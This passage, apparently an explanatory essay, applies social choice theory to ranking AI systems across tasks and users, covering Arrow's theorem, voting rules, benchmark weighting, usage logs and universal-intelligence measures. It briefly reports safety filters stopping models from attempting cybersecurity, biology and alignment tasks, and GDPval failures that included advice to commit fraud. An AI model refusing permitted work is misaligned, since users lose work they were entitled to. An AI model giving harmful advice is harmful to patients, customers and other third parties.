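# Whose tasks count when an AI system is judged good across many users

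## What is being judged when one AI system is called better for everyone

A general-purpose AI system such as a chatbot has millions of users who bring it different tasks, and it does better on some of those tasks than on others. One system may write excellent code but answer medical questions badly in a language with little text online, while another does the reverse. Anyone who calls one of them better overall has combined many results into one verdict and has decided, knowingly or not, how much each result counts. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's rankings of some options, or their levels of welfare, into a single ranking or choice. The modern theory dates from the 1950s and developed around voting and public policy, but much of it also applies to tables of test scores.

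In late 2026, two public AI systems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI builds this index by combining the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one scale. Epoch also tried both systems, and four others, on work that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees.

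In an October round of the same kind, the two companies' previous models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines that score as the share of rubric items that a system's output met. The rubric lists the points on which Epoch would judge an employee, and Epoch could hand a task over to a system that scored 100%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work at the 65% level, and the items met may be the easy ones, so the score doesn't mean that a system is two-thirds of the way there. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round had only 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. If the tasks count equally, a single one can move the average by nine points. An average over so few tasks is decent evidence about work at Epoch, but it supports only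 weak conclusions about work in general.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are level on the Epoch index but not on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. The firm chose eleven fields in which it expects the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, quantitative trading and law. It deliberately left out government and real estate, and thinks other test-makers are wrong to choose fields by their share of GDP.

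The GDPx total also depends on how refusals are scored. Safety filters sometimes stop both systems from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend). A refusal is a failure for a user who needed the work done, but counting it as one seems unfair when measuring what the system is able to do. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second leaderboard that drops those three fields and gives partial marks in law and finance, and they accept that either version could be considered correct. On the alignment tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 37.6% and Fable 5.2 scores 9.3%, according to SemiAnalysis figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If all eleven fields counted equally, alignment would account for about 2.6 of the 2.9 points between the two systems. However, OpenAI also leads on the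 second leaderboard, so its first place does not depend on alignment alone.

The Epoch index also contains splits of this kind. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores for the previous pair of models, 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering benchmarks, 167 to 164, while GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics. A programmer who chose by overall score would have picked the system that scored lower on software engineering.

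### A table of scores as an election

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proposed a way to think about such disagreements: treat them as an election. The candidates are AI agents, and the voters are environments, meaning settings that pay out a numerical reward for what an agent does. If agent A earns more reward than agent B in some environment, that environment counts as a vote for A. (In the exact version Alexander compares two agents at a time, and the candidates are three verdicts: A is more intelligent, B is more intelligent, or they are equal.)

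The same terms apply to benchmarks and to people. A voter here is anything that counts towards the verdict, whether a task, a user, a group of users or an environment. A task has no preferences, so its "ranking" of the systems is just the order of their scores on it. Each voter has a weight, which is its share of the overall verdict. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the voters' scores or rankings into one overall ranking or choice.

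Take three imaginary systems, tested on three kinds of task and scored out of 100.

| Voter | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Office documents | 60 | 66 | 64 |
| Health questions in Swahili | 40 | 55 | 70 |

One system dominates another if it is at least as good for every voter and better for some. Nobody then needs to argue about weights, and only then is "better for everyone" close to literally true. No system in this table dominates another, because A beats both rivals on coding, B on office documents, and C on the Swahili questions.

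So someone has to choose a rule. A plain average puts C first with 61.3, ahead of B with 60.3 and A with 60. If half of all requests are for coding, 40% concern office documents and 10% are health questions in Swahili, and the scores are weighted to match, A comes first with 68, followed by B with 61.9 and C with 57.6. Someone who worries most about the users a system serves worst might compare each system's lowest score. B then wins with 55, against 50 for C and 40 for A.

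| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 60 | 60.3 | 61.3 | C |
| Average, weights 50/40/10 | 68 | 61.9 | 57.6 | A |
| Lowest score | 40 | 55 | 50 | B |

Each of these rules is defensible. Equal weights treat the three kinds of task as equally important, however often people ask for them. Weighting by requests treats every request alike, so A can win despite scoring 40 on the questions where a wrong answer might do the most harm. The lowest-score rule protects whoever fares worst, however many people that is. B wins under that rule, but it also has the best average with weights of 25/60/15, at 62.9 against 62 for A and 61.4 for C. A company selling any one of the three systems could therefore truthfully advertise it as the best overall.

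### When only rankings are known

Every calculation so far used cardinal information, meaning the size of one system's lead over another. The calculations also assumed that a point on coding is worth the same as a point on Swahili health questions. When the voters are people, economists call this interpersonal comparability, the assumption that one person's gain can be meaningfully compared with another's.

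Often the evaluator has only ordinal information, such as a user's click on the better of two answers, which records the order but not the size of the gap. With only the orders kept, the table shows A, B, C on coding; B, C, A on office documents; and C, B, A on health questions. A's 20-point lead over B on coding now looks the same as B's two-point lead over C on office documents.

Rules for combining rankings are much older than AI. The Borda count gives an option points for its place on each voter's list. With 2 points for first, 1 for second and 0 for last, B scores 4, C scores 3 and A scores 2. An equivalent definition, more useful for AI systems, is that an option's Borda score is its average rate of winning against the other options across all voters. B wins two-thirds of its six head-to-head contests, C wins half and A wins a third. A Condorcet winner beats every other option in a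 head-to-head majority vote. B is also the Condorcet winner, because it beats A on office documents and health, and beats C on coding and office documents.

Borda and Condorcet agree in this example only by luck. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a case with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z. Four voters rank them XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX.

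- The Borda count puts Z first, with 25 points to 24 for Y and 20 for X.
- Instant runoff strikes out the option with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to the voters' next choice. Z goes out with six first places, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs looks at the head-to-head majorities, which in this case run in a circle: X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. It drops the narrowest of them, X's 12 to 11 over Y, and Y comes first.

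All three counts use the same ballots and the same weights. Deciding who votes and how much weight each vote gets is therefore not enough to determine the winner.

In practice AI developers mostly work with comparisons, and they commonly turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each option i one score, sᵢ, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

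P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of about 1.1 gives the leader 75%. Only differences matter, so one score can be fixed at zero. The three systems yield nine head-to-head results, one for each pair on each task. With C at zero, the best fit to those results puts B at about 0.47 and A at about −0.47, which gives B a 72% chance of beating A. That is fairly close to B's overall record of two wins in three against A. But the model gives the same 72% on every task, including coding, where A is 20 points ahead, because one score per option cannot represent differences in what voters want.

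The same problem arises in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of making a language model helpful and safe, people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives any response a number, so that its numbers predict these choices as well as possible. Finally, the developer trains the AI system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the fitting step assumes a single true reward function behind everybody's choices and treats disagreement as noise. If people in fact want different things, the fitting step is itself an aggregation rule, which they call "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

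### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no ordinal rule can avoid all of these troubles. He set out five modest-sounding requirements for a rule that combines voters' rankings into one overall ranking.

- Any rankings allowed. The rule gives a result whatever rankings the voters hold, however odd the combination.
- A proper ranking. The result compares every pair of options and never runs in a circle: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
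- Unanimity. If every voter puts A above B, so does the result.
- Independence. Whether A or B comes out higher depends only on how the voters order A and B. Where they place C makes no difference.
- No dictator. There is no single voter whose preference for one option over another always becomes the overall preference, whatever the others think.

Arrow's theorem states that with finitely many voters and three or more options, no ordinal rule meets all five.

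The running example shows how the familiar rules fail. Suppose A's developer improves its Swahili health answers, raising the score from 40 to 60. The order on health questions changes from C, B, A to C, A, B, but every voter still orders B and C as before. The Borda count had B ahead of C by 4 points to 3, and now gives all three systems 3 points each. B has lost its lead over C because A changed, so the Borda count breaks independence. Majority voting respects independence because it compares each pair separately, but on the new scores it produces a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tasks to one.

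One could also rank the systems alphabetically, which ignores the voters and violates unanimity, or rank them by a single test, which makes that test a dictator. Alexander argues against using a single test. For any agent and any one deterministic environment, another agent can earn exactly the same reward by ignoring what happens and repeating the first agent's actions in order. One fixed test therefore cannot distinguish ability from memorised answers.

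Arrow's result requires that any rankings be allowed, but the rankings that tasks produce cannot vary in every possible way. A system that is good at one kind of coding, for example, is usually good at another. Alexander raises a similar doubt about environments. How they rank one pair of agents constrains how they rank other pairs, so Arrow's assumptions do not strictly hold and some other solution might exist. Alexander conjectures that the constraints are too complicated to exploit easily, but this does not rule out such a solution. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual practical conclusion from the work that followed Arrow, which is that combining rankings without dictators, ruling cliques or vetoes requires relaxing independence and letting the verdict between two options depend partly on which other options are on the list.

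Another solution is to use more than rankings. After the improvement to A, the ordinal rules give a three-way tie, while all three score-based rules pick A, which has a plain average of 66.7, a 50/40/10 average of 70 and a lowest score of 60. Averages also satisfy independence, since changing A's scores does not alter the average of B or C. Arrow's theorem does not rule out averages, because it covers only rules that work from orders. But an average is meaningful only if a point on one task can be compared with a point on another, and rankings do not contain that information, however many voters supply them.

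## Choosing who and what gets counted

Someone has to choose the rows in a table of scores before anyone can average them. Seth Baum (2020), a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examined a broader version of this problem in proposals to build AI that acts on the combined ethical views of society. He objects that society has no single combined view, and that designers first have to settle standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them).

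Anyone who tests AI systems makes the same three decisions about standing, measurement, and aggregation. In a benchmark of office work, standing is the list of jobs, measurement is the grading, and aggregation is the rule that produces the total. Voting cannot settle standing, because someone must first decide who may vote. Standing is also easy to overlook. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that attempts to align AI with human values tend to rely on social aggregation, often implicitly. Much the same is true of benchmarks, where the list of tasks can look like a technical detail.

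### What one vote stands for

Five units are in common use or easy to imagine, and there is something to be said for each.

- Persons. Every user has the same weight, as in an election, however much or little they use the system.
- Requests. A company can count these from its logs, and the count follows what people actually ask for. But a request is a loose unit. Someone who splits a job into ten messages gets ten votes for it, and a program that sends requests automatically may get thousands.
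- Hours of work. A day-long audit counts for more than a two-line email, which seems right. Slow work also counts for more than quick work, which is harder to defend.
- Money. Wages and prices show what somebody was willing to pay for. Unpaid care counts for nothing on this measure, and badly paid work counts for little.
- Occupations. Small trades get the same hearing as large ones. The result then depends on where the classification draws its lines, since dividing "engineer" into "mechanical engineer" and "industrial engineer" doubles the engineers' votes.

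In a hypothetical office, 10 programmers each send an AI system 90 requests a week and 50 clerks each send two, so the programmers send 900 of the 1,000 requests. A programmer's request replaces two minutes of work and a clerk's replaces half an hour. Each week, the requests replace 30 hours of programming at $100 an hour and 50 hours of clerical work at $20 an hour. System D handles 90% of the programmers' requests well and 60% of the clerks'. System E handles 80% of each group's requests well.

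| Unit counted | Programmers' share of the weight | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 16.7% | 65% | 80% |
| Request | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| Hour of work | 37.5% | 71.3% | 80% |
| Wages | 75% | 82.5% | 80% |
| Occupation | 50% | 75% | 80% |

D wins whenever the programmers hold more than two-thirds of the weight, as they do if the office counts requests or wages. An office manager who looked only at the request logs would therefore buy D, even though five-sixths of the staff would be better off with E.

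### How work benchmarks choose

To build *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the largest total wages among those that were mostly digital. To identify digital occupations, they used a language model to label every task listed for each occupation in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, with more weight given to frequent, important and relevant tasks. Workers in the 44 selected occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

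Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The headline figures come from 220 of these, five from each occupation. Experts in the occupation compare unlabelled work from a system and a professional, and the headline figure is the share of the system's work that they consider at least as good as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results, at 47.6%.

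Patwardhan and colleagues describe no weighting by wages or GDP in this figure. Each occupation has five tasks, so each appears to count for one forty-fourth of the total, or 2.3%. General and operations managers together earn $477 billion a year, about 16% of the wages in the benchmark, and concierges earn $1.8 billion, or 0.06%, but both groups have five tasks. The five occupations in health care earn almost 20% of the wages and the five in real estate about 2%, but each set supplies 11% of the tasks. Money therefore affects which occupations are included, but apparently not how much each one counts. This is a sensible way to get variety from a small test, but it does not support reading a score of 47.6% as the share of economic value that a system can produce.

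Weighting the tasks by value would create a different problem. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate each task's value by multiplying the hours it takes by the median hourly wage. The median task is worth $175 and the most valuable $4,114. Under value weighting, the most valuable task would make up nearly 5% of the total, about ten times its share when all tasks count equally.

The same tension appears in results from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of paid freelance projects from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Its 240 projects came mostly from people who work through the online marketplace Upwork. The researchers started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and dropped some, including those that need physical labour or contact with the client or a team. The final set spans 23 categories, including architecture, game development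 and audio production. A project counts as automated if evaluators think the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it.

Mazeika and colleagues report both the share of projects each system completed and the money it would have earned. xAI's Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but GPT-5 would have earned more, $1,180 against $858. The percentages correspond to five projects and four, so they are poor evidence about which system was better, and both systems are now well out of date. The two measures still rank the systems differently, because GPT-5's four projects happened to pay more in total than Grok 4's five.

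Both benchmarks start from what employers or clients pay for, whereas *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from what workers would like to hand over. It uses WORKBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to take over each duty in their job. Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average rating above 3 and then ranked them by total wages, so pay still influences the list. The benchmark has 130 tasks in 35 occupations. Reporters, for instance, most want help with checking facts against reference material. One JobBench task therefore requires an agent to cross-check water-quality records from several years, while a GDPval task for reporters is to edit an article from sources already gathered.

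OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval and 38.9% on the harder half of JobBench. The two tests differ in too many ways to conclude from these scores that AI is worst at what workers most want done. JobBench's files often conflict, and its graders give credit for a chain of reasoning only if every step passes. Results within JobBench are easier to compare, and they differ by field much as those in the Epoch index do. Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 overall by 45.9% to 42.7%, but GPT-5.5 led in business and finance by 47.7% to 46.1%.

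JobBench also considers what workers want but not what their customers want. A call-centre worker may be glad to hand over angry complaints to an AI system, while the customers would much rather speak to a person.

The testing company Artificial Analysis avoids part of this problem by publishing separate indexes for different professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* covers six fields: finance and accounting, strategy and operations, law, health care, engineering, and economics. Each index weights capabilities by how often they appear in that field's tasks. Completing workflows across business software makes up 35% of the strategy and operations index but only 5% of the legal one, so a system that gains 20 points on that capability rises seven points in the first index and one point in the second.

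How often a capability is needed can be a poor guide to how much it matters. Avoiding invented facts makes up 15% of the legal index, 10% of the health care index and 5% of the strategy index, and has no separate weight in the engineering or economics indexes. Yet filing one invented court case may harm a lawyer more than a year of faster drafting has helped. The indexes also reuse general tests. HLE-Diamond, a set of hard questions from many academic subjects, supplies the reasoning score for law, health care and finance. As a result, much of the legal index comes from tasks that lawyers would not recognise as legal work.

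### Which work the benchmarks miss

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of benchmarks with the labour market. Wang and colleagues compared 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with all 1,016 US occupations in O\*NET. The benchmarks are for AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, for example by using a web browser or running code. The researchers used GPT-5 to identify the fields of work and skills each task involved from its description. Human annotators checked a sample and agreed with about nine in ten of GPT-5's choices.

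The tasks are heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work (mainly programming), which employs 7.6% of US workers. Several other largely digital fields barely appear.

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Management is the largest economic gap, because it accounts for a large part of the country's total pay. Badly paid, labour-intensive fields such as personal care also get little attention, so high pay alone doesn't explain what test-makers choose. The skills the benchmarks concentrate on are getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. The benchmarks hardly test interacting with other people, which almost every job requires.

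Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience. Test-makers favour tasks they can describe in a few sentences and check automatically, and programming meets both requirements. A fair counterargument, which Wang and colleagues partly make themselves, is that better programming also helps people in other fields, because they can use the software. This would justify giving programming more weight than its share of employment, but programming tests would still not measure whether a system can manage a project or negotiate a lease.

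Wang and colleagues also had to choose which tasks to count, because three of the 43 benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) contain 68% of all the tasks, many of them near-copies of each other. For the larger benchmarks, they drew tasks in small batches and stopped when new batches added almost no new kinds of work. That left 10,288 tasks, with no benchmark supplying more than about 8%. This seems better than letting three test-makers dominate the results. But it means the clustering describes the variety of tasks more than their number, and a count of all 72,342 could look rather different.

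Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, warn that a benchmark may sample a small part of an occupation and still carry the name of the whole profession. GDPval has the widest coverage of the 43 benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study, but its 220 tasks involve only 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted. Grading can narrow coverage further, so a row in the table may represent only the part of the job that was easy to check. Hua and colleagues examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, and found that in 13 of them a system could corrupt the source data and still pass every test.

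### Weighting by actual use

Usage logs are an obvious alternative to this selection because they record what people brought to the system, so no committee has to guess which tasks matter. They also include tasks that wages and job titles miss, such as recipes, homework and worries about a rash. A company deciding whether a new model will serve its current customers better than the old one would struggle to find better weights than those based on these customers' requests, perhaps with a cap on how much the heaviest users count.

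People mostly use a system for what it already does well, which can distort its average success rate. Suppose 100 people try an assistant. It succeeds 90% of the time for the 80 who write in English and 40% of the time for the 20 who write in Swahili. If everyone sends the same number of requests, the average success rate is 80%. If half of the Swahili users then stop using it, the average rises to 84.4%. If the other half stop too, it reaches 90%, even though the system has not improved.

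The departures also distort decisions about what to improve. With all 100 people present, raising the success rate in Swahili from 40% to 80% would add eight points to the average. Once half of the Swahili speakers have left, the same improvement adds 4.4 points, and once they have all left, it adds nothing. A developer who follows these weights will see less and less reason to fix the problem that drove people away.

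A related objection from Patwardhan and colleagues is that figures on AI use lag behind what AI can do, much as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. This is one reason they test capabilities directly. But they choose occupations based on wages, which also reflect an economy that has not yet adjusted to AI.

People can also manipulate usage weights. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that if an AI system takes its values from society as a whole, people could try to bias the system by shifting society's combined values. Shifting a request count is far easier, since anyone with a script and a modest budget can add a million requests of any kind. Counting verified people instead of requests makes this harder, but it still omits those who stopped using the system.

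An evaluator can partly fix this by setting each group's weight from data outside the logs, such as the number of people who speak a language, and using the logs only to decide which tasks matter within the group. In the Swahili example, the average would then stay at 80% however many people left. But if a whole group has left, the logs contain nothing about what its members want, so the evaluator has to ask them. Surveys like WORKBank show that this is possible, at least for duties already named and listed on a questionnaire.

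### People outside the logs

Some people never appear in the logs. They may lack a reliable internet connection, be unable to afford a subscription, or have an employer or government that blocks the service. If 40 people in 100 have access to a system and it succeeds on 90% of their requests, the success rate in the logs is 90%, even though the other 60 people get nothing. Leaving those 60 out is fine when the claim is about users, but a claim that the system benefits everyone has to be based on all 100 people.

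Speakers of poorly served languages can be missing from the tests as well as the logs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that JobBench does not represent workplaces outside the US or ones that use other languages. GDPval draws its sectors, wages and occupations from US statistics, and Wang and colleagues measure gaps against US employment. Even a benchmark that matched the US labour market perfectly would give no weight to most of the world's workers.

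An AI system also affects people who never use it, such as the patient whose doctor consults it, the applicant whose CV it sorts, and the reader of an article it helped to write. Clicks and subscriptions don't show how they fared, so counting these people means measuring outcomes, which takes longer and costs more than asking users which answer they preferred.

GDPval illustrates what a user-centred score can hide. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to review a set of tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional. The experts most often judged GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker. About 3% of the failures were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses, advice to commit fraud and suggestions that would cause physical harm. Much of the harm from such failures would fall on patients, customers and other people who are not the user. The headline win rate counts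 a catastrophic failure as one loss, the same as work that was acceptable but slightly weaker.

This matters most in government, where officials use the system and the decisions affect the public. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, used research on public administration to set criteria for a suitable benchmark. It should test realistic public-sector tasks, link them into whole processes, and report a system's running costs and how fairly it treats different groups. They found no paper that met all the criteria among 1,304 on agent benchmarks. Of these papers, 20.7% reported costs, only 1.9% reported fairness measures, and one reported both.

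A language model did most of the classifying, and it was stricter than the human reviewers about what counts as public-sector work. In the sample that both examined, it accepted 15.2% of papers and the humans accepted 23.5%. It may therefore have missed some relevant benchmarks. The shortage of fairness measures is harder to explain away, because on that point the model and the humans gave almost the same rate, at 9.1% and 8.8%. (The sample deliberately included extra papers of the rarer kinds, which is why these rates are so much higher than 1.9%.)

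Rystrøm and colleagues also point out that fairness has no single definition. It may mean equal performance for every group when a system sorts job applications, while in medical diagnosis, reaching a minimum standard for everyone may matter more, even if the system does better for some. An agency could adopt either standard, but applying it requires separate results for each group, which an overall average does not provide.

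## Whether counting every possible task avoids the choice

Every benchmark described so far leaves out some tasks, and its builders chose which ones. One apparent way to avoid that choice is to count every possible task. Nobody could run such a test, but it might still define "better overall" without relying on anyone's selection. Mathematicians have worked out fairly precisely what each of several versions of this idea achieves.

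### Equal weights for every problem

The simplest version counts every possible problem equally. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that every method of learning from data then has the same average performance on cases it has not yet seen.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with someone who tries to predict each morning, from previous mornings alone, whether breakfast will be tasty. Three days have eight possible histories. A learner is any fixed rule for guessing the next day's result from the days so far, and there are 128 such rules. Two of them, "Copy" and "Contrary", both guess tasty on the first day. After that, Copy guesses the same as the previous day's result, and Contrary guesses the opposite. The table writes 1 for tasty and 0 for not tasty.

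| History | Copy's correct guesses | Contrary's correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 |
| 101 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 2 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Each learner gets all three guesses right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three histories and none right in one history. The other 126 learners have the same record. Any guess is right under one of the day's two outcomes and wrong under the other, so each pattern of right and wrong guesses occurs in exactly one history.

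The tie depends on the weights. If the two steady histories, 111 and 000, count double, Copy gets 17 guesses right out of 30 and Contrary gets 13. Equal weights are not neutral, because they amount to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. After two tasty breakfasts, 111 and 110 still count the same. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) makes the general point that learning is impossible if all possible worlds are equally likely.

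Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that Wolpert defended equal weights by arguing that unequal weights could as easily favour one learner as another, so anyone who prefers a learner must first show that the world suits it. They reply that equal weights are also an assumption, and that Wolpert never justified it. They seem right, because giving every conceivable task the same weight is a strong claim about which tasks matter, and an implausible one, since most conceivable tasks have no pattern to find.

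A related theorem covers optimisation, the search for the best of many candidate solutions. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods perform equally well exactly when the problems are equally likely and the set of problems is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the scores among a problem's candidate solutions always produces another problem in the set. Real problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, two delivery routes that differ by one turn usually have similar lengths, and shuffling the lengths at random would destroy that pattern.

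A weaker conclusion holds without any weights. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) considers learners that see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and succeed if they predict every digit correctly from some point on. Any learner succeeds on only a countable set of sequences (one that can be written as a numbered list) and fails on an uncountable set, which is larger. No learner succeeds everywhere that its rivals do, so the learners cannot be ranked by dominance either.

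### Weighting tasks by their simplicity

Instead of treating all tasks alike, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give simple ones more weight. They define an agent's intelligence as its performance across all computable environments, meaning all settings that a computer program could describe, including ones with an element of chance. For an agent π, the formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

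where the sum runs over every environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, with a maximum of 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has about one in a million.

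Legg and Hutter had to use unequal weights, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity over infinitely many environments. They defend their particular weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in faces the same problem, and Legg and Hutter want a measure that, on average, rewards it for expecting the simpler pattern.

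This is a serious defence. The no-free-lunch theorems do not apply to it, because the weights are no longer uniform, and it ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that records which actions led to reward scores higher than one that acts at random. It also scores higher than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which is superb in one fairly complex environment and useless in the rest.

But Occam's razor is a principle for guessing what the world is like, and it gives no reason to think simple tasks matter more to people. A realistic simulation of a patient asking for medical advice in Swahili would need an extremely long program, so it would have almost no weight, however many patients there were. Alexander objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial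 Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance over a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any shortest program, because a single translation program works for all of them. This constant matters little when the descriptions are long, but in the formula for intelligence a difference of c bits can multiply or divide a weight by 2 to the power c.

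Suppose agent F earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.3 in an auction, while agent G earns 0.4 in the maze and 0.8 in the auction. On the first machine, the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the auction takes 5. On the second, the maze takes 6 bits and the auction takes 3. With the other environments left out, the scores are as follows.

| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of auction | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
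| First | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.122 | 0.075 |
| Second | 1/64 | 1/8 | 0.052 | 0.106 |

No description changed by more than three bits, but the order of the agents reversed. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this can happen, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine is simple.

Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. AIXI is a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score on a given machine. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. A different machine can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

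The method also works in reverse. For any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, Leike and Hutter find a machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as they like. That machine gives most weight to an environment that works normally while an agent follows the chosen behaviour and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it.

These machines are rigged and nobody would use them, and the theorem doesn't show that sensible machines disagree much. But "sensible" is hard to define. One proposal is to require short translation programs between the chosen machine and some standard one, but a rigged machine can meet that requirement. Consider a machine that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy whenever the policy's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum. It needs at most ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, and translating the other way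 takes little more than a description of the policy, which may also be short. Someone also still has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter report that an earlier attempt to derive a natural machine mathematically failed.

Counting every task also makes dominance useless. If two agents act differently in some situation, one can always build an environment that leads both to that situation, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first agent's action and 0 forever for any other. Another environment can reward only the second agent's action in the same way. Leike and Hutter use environments of this kind to prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. This test therefore could not rank an excellent system above a hopeless one, even if the excellent one dominated on every task that anyone has ever wanted done.

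### How Arrow's proof works

Alexander's election among environments, described earlier, uses no numerical weights. A lead of 10,000 in one environment counts for no more than a lead of 0.00001 in another. Alexander defends this by pointing out that for every environment there is another that differs only in having rewards 10,000 times larger, so the size of a lead means little. No single environment can settle the comparison, so the election has to combine the votes of many, and Arrow's theorem limits how it can do that. The theorem's proof shows where the limit comes from and why it matters whether the number of voters is finite.

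Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, sets out the proof in three steps, which concern decisive groups. A group of voters is decisive if the overall ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever the other voters think.

A group that gets its way on one pair of options gets its way on every pair. Suppose the group gets its way on A over B even when every other voter prefers B. Now let its members rank the options A, B, C, while everyone else puts B above both A and C. The overall ranking puts A above B because the group gets its way on that pair, and B above C because everyone agrees, so it must also put A above C. We assumed nothing about how the other voters order A and C, so by independence the group gets its way on A over C whatever they think. Similar arguments cover the other pairs.

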